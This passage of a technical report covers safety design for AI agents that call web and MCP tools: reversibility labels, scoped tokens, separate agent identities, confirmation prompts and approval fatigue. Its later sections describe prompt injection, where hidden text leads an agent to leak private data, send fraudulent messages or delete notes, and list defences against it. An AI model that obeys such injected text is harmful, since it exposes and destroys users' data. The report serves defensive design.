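The proposals have moved slowly. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group in April 2026 to consider them together, but the group can only make recommendations. Its agenda included checks before a particular call, which could help because the danger often depends on the arguments. The same hook that harmlessly deletes an empty notebook can also erase 400 notes. In late November, the protocol's list of final and accepted proposals still contained no new annotations, including any for reversibility.

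WebMCP has moved a little further. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a 14 May meeting, records a debate about which word to use. Johann Hofmann leaned towards "reversible" because people like to explore software by trying things and undoing them, but he wasn't sure how to classify a calendar invitation sent to other people. Victor Huang of Microsoft thought an invitation could be both consequential and destructive. The group agreed only to collect use cases.

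Google's Dominic Farolino suggested putting such details in the hook's description, where the model would have more context. Hofmann objected that the label wasn't meant for the model. Ordinary code can act on a fixed label, for instance by hiding risky hooks from a model that the program doesn't trust with them, but it can't do this reliably with free text.

By September, Google was telling developers to apply a label called `consequentialHint` to "high-stakes or non-reversible actions", such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user first (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The label is useful for deciding when to ask the user, but it doesn't indicate whether an action can be undone. For example, a flight booking with free cancellation is consequential but reversible.

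Shared definitions would help, but the MACH Alliance, an industry group, points out that nobody has published a common list of which shopping actions are reversible. Even with a list, people might apply it differently, as Sufi's later ratings of MCP tools suggest. An application can avoid some of these problems by returning facts, such as "the user can restore this notebook until 4 January", instead of a single label.

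### Credentials that limit the agent

A credential is closer to a contract, because the application can enforce it. Suppose the user gives the agent a token with this content:

```
user:       dana
agent:      tidy-notes
may:        read notes, archive notes
notebooks:  "Travel 2023"
expires:    10:30 today
```

If the agent calls `delete_notebook` with this token, the server rejects the call, regardless of how the model interpreted the request or whether Dana would have clicked Approve. The token limits the damage, but the agent can still archive the wrong notes in that notebook.

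This works only if the scope limits actions as well as data, and Railway's project tokens didn't limit actions. Even a short-lived token can allow a quick deletion during the task, but one left in a file, like the token at PocketOS, would probably have expired before an agent found it.

Users don't know in advance which permissions a task will need, so they tend to grant too many. MCP's November 2025 revision lets the client ask for permissions in stages (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The notes server could start the agent with permission only to read. When the agent first tries to archive something, the server replies that the token lacks this permission, and the client asks Dana whether to add it. The July 2026 revision brought MCP's authorization closer to how companies already use OAuth and OpenID Connect, two common standards for granting access and signing in (Model Context Protocol,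 2026).

### Borrowing the user's identity

With WebMCP, the agent uses the user's login, so if Dana is allowed to delete notebooks, the agent is too. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) lists this as a basic assumption and adds that agents may also have the user's history and payment details.

*Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, a list of problems in an early project from 2025, includes the need to give an agent fewer permissions than its user has. The NHI Mgmt Group, which deals with the credentials that software uses, says companies can no longer assume that one person is accountable for each session. If the log records only that Dana deleted the notebook at 10:04, her employer can't tell whether she or her agent did it.

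An agent can instead have its own identity, as a new employee would. The application can then record the agent's actions separately, give it fewer permissions and cut off its access without locking Dana out. MCP's final proposals include support for a form of OAuth in which a program signs in as itself, which suits a job that runs overnight with no user present.

But a separate account can give a user too much power. Suppose an agent is allowed to archive every note in a company, and a guest with access to one notebook asks it to archive the rest. If the application checks only the agent's permissions, it accepts the call. It is safer to use a token that names both the user and the agent, like Dana's above, and to allow only what both are permitted to do.

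### How WebMCP asks the user

Early versions of WebMCP's draft include a function called `requestUserInteraction`, with which a hook can pause and ask the user something. For the notes application, it could work like this:

```
delete_notebook(notebook_id):
  look up the notebook's name and contents
  call requestUserInteraction, and in the page show:
    "Delete Travel 2023 and its 40 notes?
     A colleague edited six of them this week."
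  if the user clicks Cancel:
    return "The user declined. Nothing was deleted."
  delete the notebook and return the result
```

The application is well placed to write this question because it has the data. But the question appears only if the developer has included it, and a malicious page is unlikely to warn its visitors. At the May meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user always sees the request, and he pointed out that an abusive site could also keep pestering people with requests. Huang, by contrast, worried that a user who had already made a decision with the agent would have to make it again for the page.

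The function also works only if the user is looking at the page. If an agent runs a browser on a remote server and the user talks to it through a phone, the user can't see a dialog in that browser. In June the group therefore discussed replacing the function with `requestUserInput`, which would have up to three modes, according to W3C's minutes. It agreed to specify the "interactive" mode first, in which the page itself displays the question, and left the other two for later. In the "form" mode, the agent's program would display the question and pass back the answer. In the "url" mode, the user would open a separate address, so that information such as a password never reaches the agent.

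The proposal's overall security is also unsettled. A discussion document from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group describes three protections in the early 2026 design: the browser keeps each site's hooks separate, pages must use an encrypted connection, and a user is supposed to be present. It criticises the design for letting sites register hooks without any visible notice, whereas a site must ask to use the camera. WebMCP's designers approved their security and privacy text in June and sent it out for review. W3C minutes show that the threat model, a systematic account of possible attacks and who could carry them out, was still a draft in August.

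Farolino argues that most of the risk doesn't come from WebMCP. In the W3C TAG's discussion, he said that an agent can already type personal information into an ordinary form on the wrong site, and that no function in a web page can prevent this. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, agreed but said that anything browsers build in permanently should improve on the current situation. Each is partly right, because the browser or the agent's program has to protect data across sites, but WebMCP's designers can still decide whether users learn about a hook before an agent calls it.

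### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation prompt protects data only if people read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying attention to what they approve. When Anthropic launched auto mode, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

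A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of the prompts. Anthropic's comparison of people with an automatic check is much stronger evidence. As Hyrax summarises it, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier, a model that judges whether each command is risky, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

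The testers got worse as they tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Even the testers' early rate is low, so fatigue is only part of the explanation. Many people may be unable to tell what a line of shell code will delete by reading it.

In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. They may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous. Still, it makes sense to ask for one decision about a meaningful set of changes, as with a staged change, instead of twelve decisions about twelve notes.

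### Fewer prompts or finer labels

According to the March post, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while companies that adopt agents want more labels than MCP has so that they can set detailed rules.

The first camp has a good case when the agent is programming. An agent that works on a copy in a sandbox can delete the whole copy without harming the original, and nobody has to approve each command. In August, Anthropic made automatic checks the default for most individual and team plans of Claude Code. It reports that team and enterprise customers who use them ship about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose the feature may already have differed from the others.

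But Anthropic also describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. They are less useful for the hooks in this report. When an agent calls `delete_notebook` on Dana's live account, the notebook is on the company's server, outside any sandbox on her computer. A sandbox can block the connection, but then the agent can't use the notes application at all. Here, a narrow token and a 30-day trash folder are more useful than isolation.

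The companies' wish for finer labels is reasonable where one organisation runs both the agent and the servers, because it can check that its labels are true. An automatic rule can then require approval for permanent deletions and allow archiving without it, which also reduces the number of prompts. For a server found on the internet, more labels would mean more claims that the client can't trust. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, so the application still needs its own limits.

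### Prompt injection

Even an agent that is trying to do what its user wants can be misled by prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that a model mistakes for instructions from its user. This works because a model receives the user's request and everything it reads as one sequence of text, with no dependable boundary between them. Chrome for Developers (2026) distinguishes two routes in WebMCP. A malicious site can hide instructions in a hook's name or description, and an honest site can return malicious text that someone else wrote, for example in a comment.

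Marking content as untrusted helps the program decide how to handle it. WebMCP has an `untrustedContentHint` for hooks that return text from users or outside sources. MCP's `openWorldHint` overlaps with it only partly. For example, `search_notes` in the notes application reads only the application's own data, but a note may contain a passage the user copied from a web page.

The damage depends on which hooks the agent can use together. Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls some of the content can then try to make the agent read the private data and send it away. The table shows how three ordinary hooks add up:

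| Hook in the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | Yes | If notes contain other people's text | No |
| `read_web_page` | No | Yes | Possibly, through the addresses it requests |
| `send_message` | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each hook might come from a different company's server, and none of those companies would see the combination. The combination is visible to the program around the model, so that program has to check the session as a whole. Researchers have demonstrated the problem with a calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The NHI Mgmt Group also reports three flaws, since fixed, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Text that arrived as a sales enquiry could make an agent leak customer data and send fraudulent messages under the agent's identity.

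An attacker needs less to delete data than to steal it. An agent that reads untrusted text and can call `delete_notebook` could destroy a user's notes even if it can't send data out. A program that checks only for the full trifecta would miss this risk.

### Defences that don't depend on the model

Chrome's guidance divides defences into fixed rules, which ordinary code applies the same way every time, and probabilistic defences, which depend on a model's judgment. Probabilistic defences include telling the model to treat marked text as data, scanning text for hidden instructions, and having a separate model compare each planned call with the user's request. This checking model typically doesn't receive the untrusted text, so the text can't mislead it directly. But it might well approve the deletion of "Travel 2023", because that call fits a request to clear out old trips.

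Fixed rules can break the dangerous combination itself. The simplest is to leave out a hook the task doesn't need. An agent that sorts notes has no use for `send_message`. Where the task needs everything, the program can change the rules during the session:

```
The agent searches Dana's own notes
  reading, archiving and sending are allowed

The agent reads a web page
  the program marks the session as exposed to untrusted text

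The agent calls send_message or delete_notebook
  the program asks Dana first and shows her the full call
```

This adds a prompt only when the risk has risen, so people should have fewer to click through. It can still be too strict, because an agent that browses the web will be in the exposed state almost from the start.

Browsers can also limit where an agent goes. Google says Chrome hides embedded content from sites unrelated to the task and checks whether a new site is relevant before the agent opens it. A fixed rule blocks any web address the model writes unless it is known and public, since an invented address could carry private data out.

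Programs differ in how much they rely on a page's own labels. Under Chrome's guidance, developers of agents should assume that a hook changes data unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. Google's demonstration extension always accepts the labels, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). That is acceptable for testing a developer's own site but not for browsing unfamiliar ones. According to its documentation, agent-browser, a tool for browsing with agents, applies its own confirmation policy even when a page labels a hook read-only. This stricter rule is better for unfamiliar sites because the check is supposed to guard against the site, which supplies both the description and the label.
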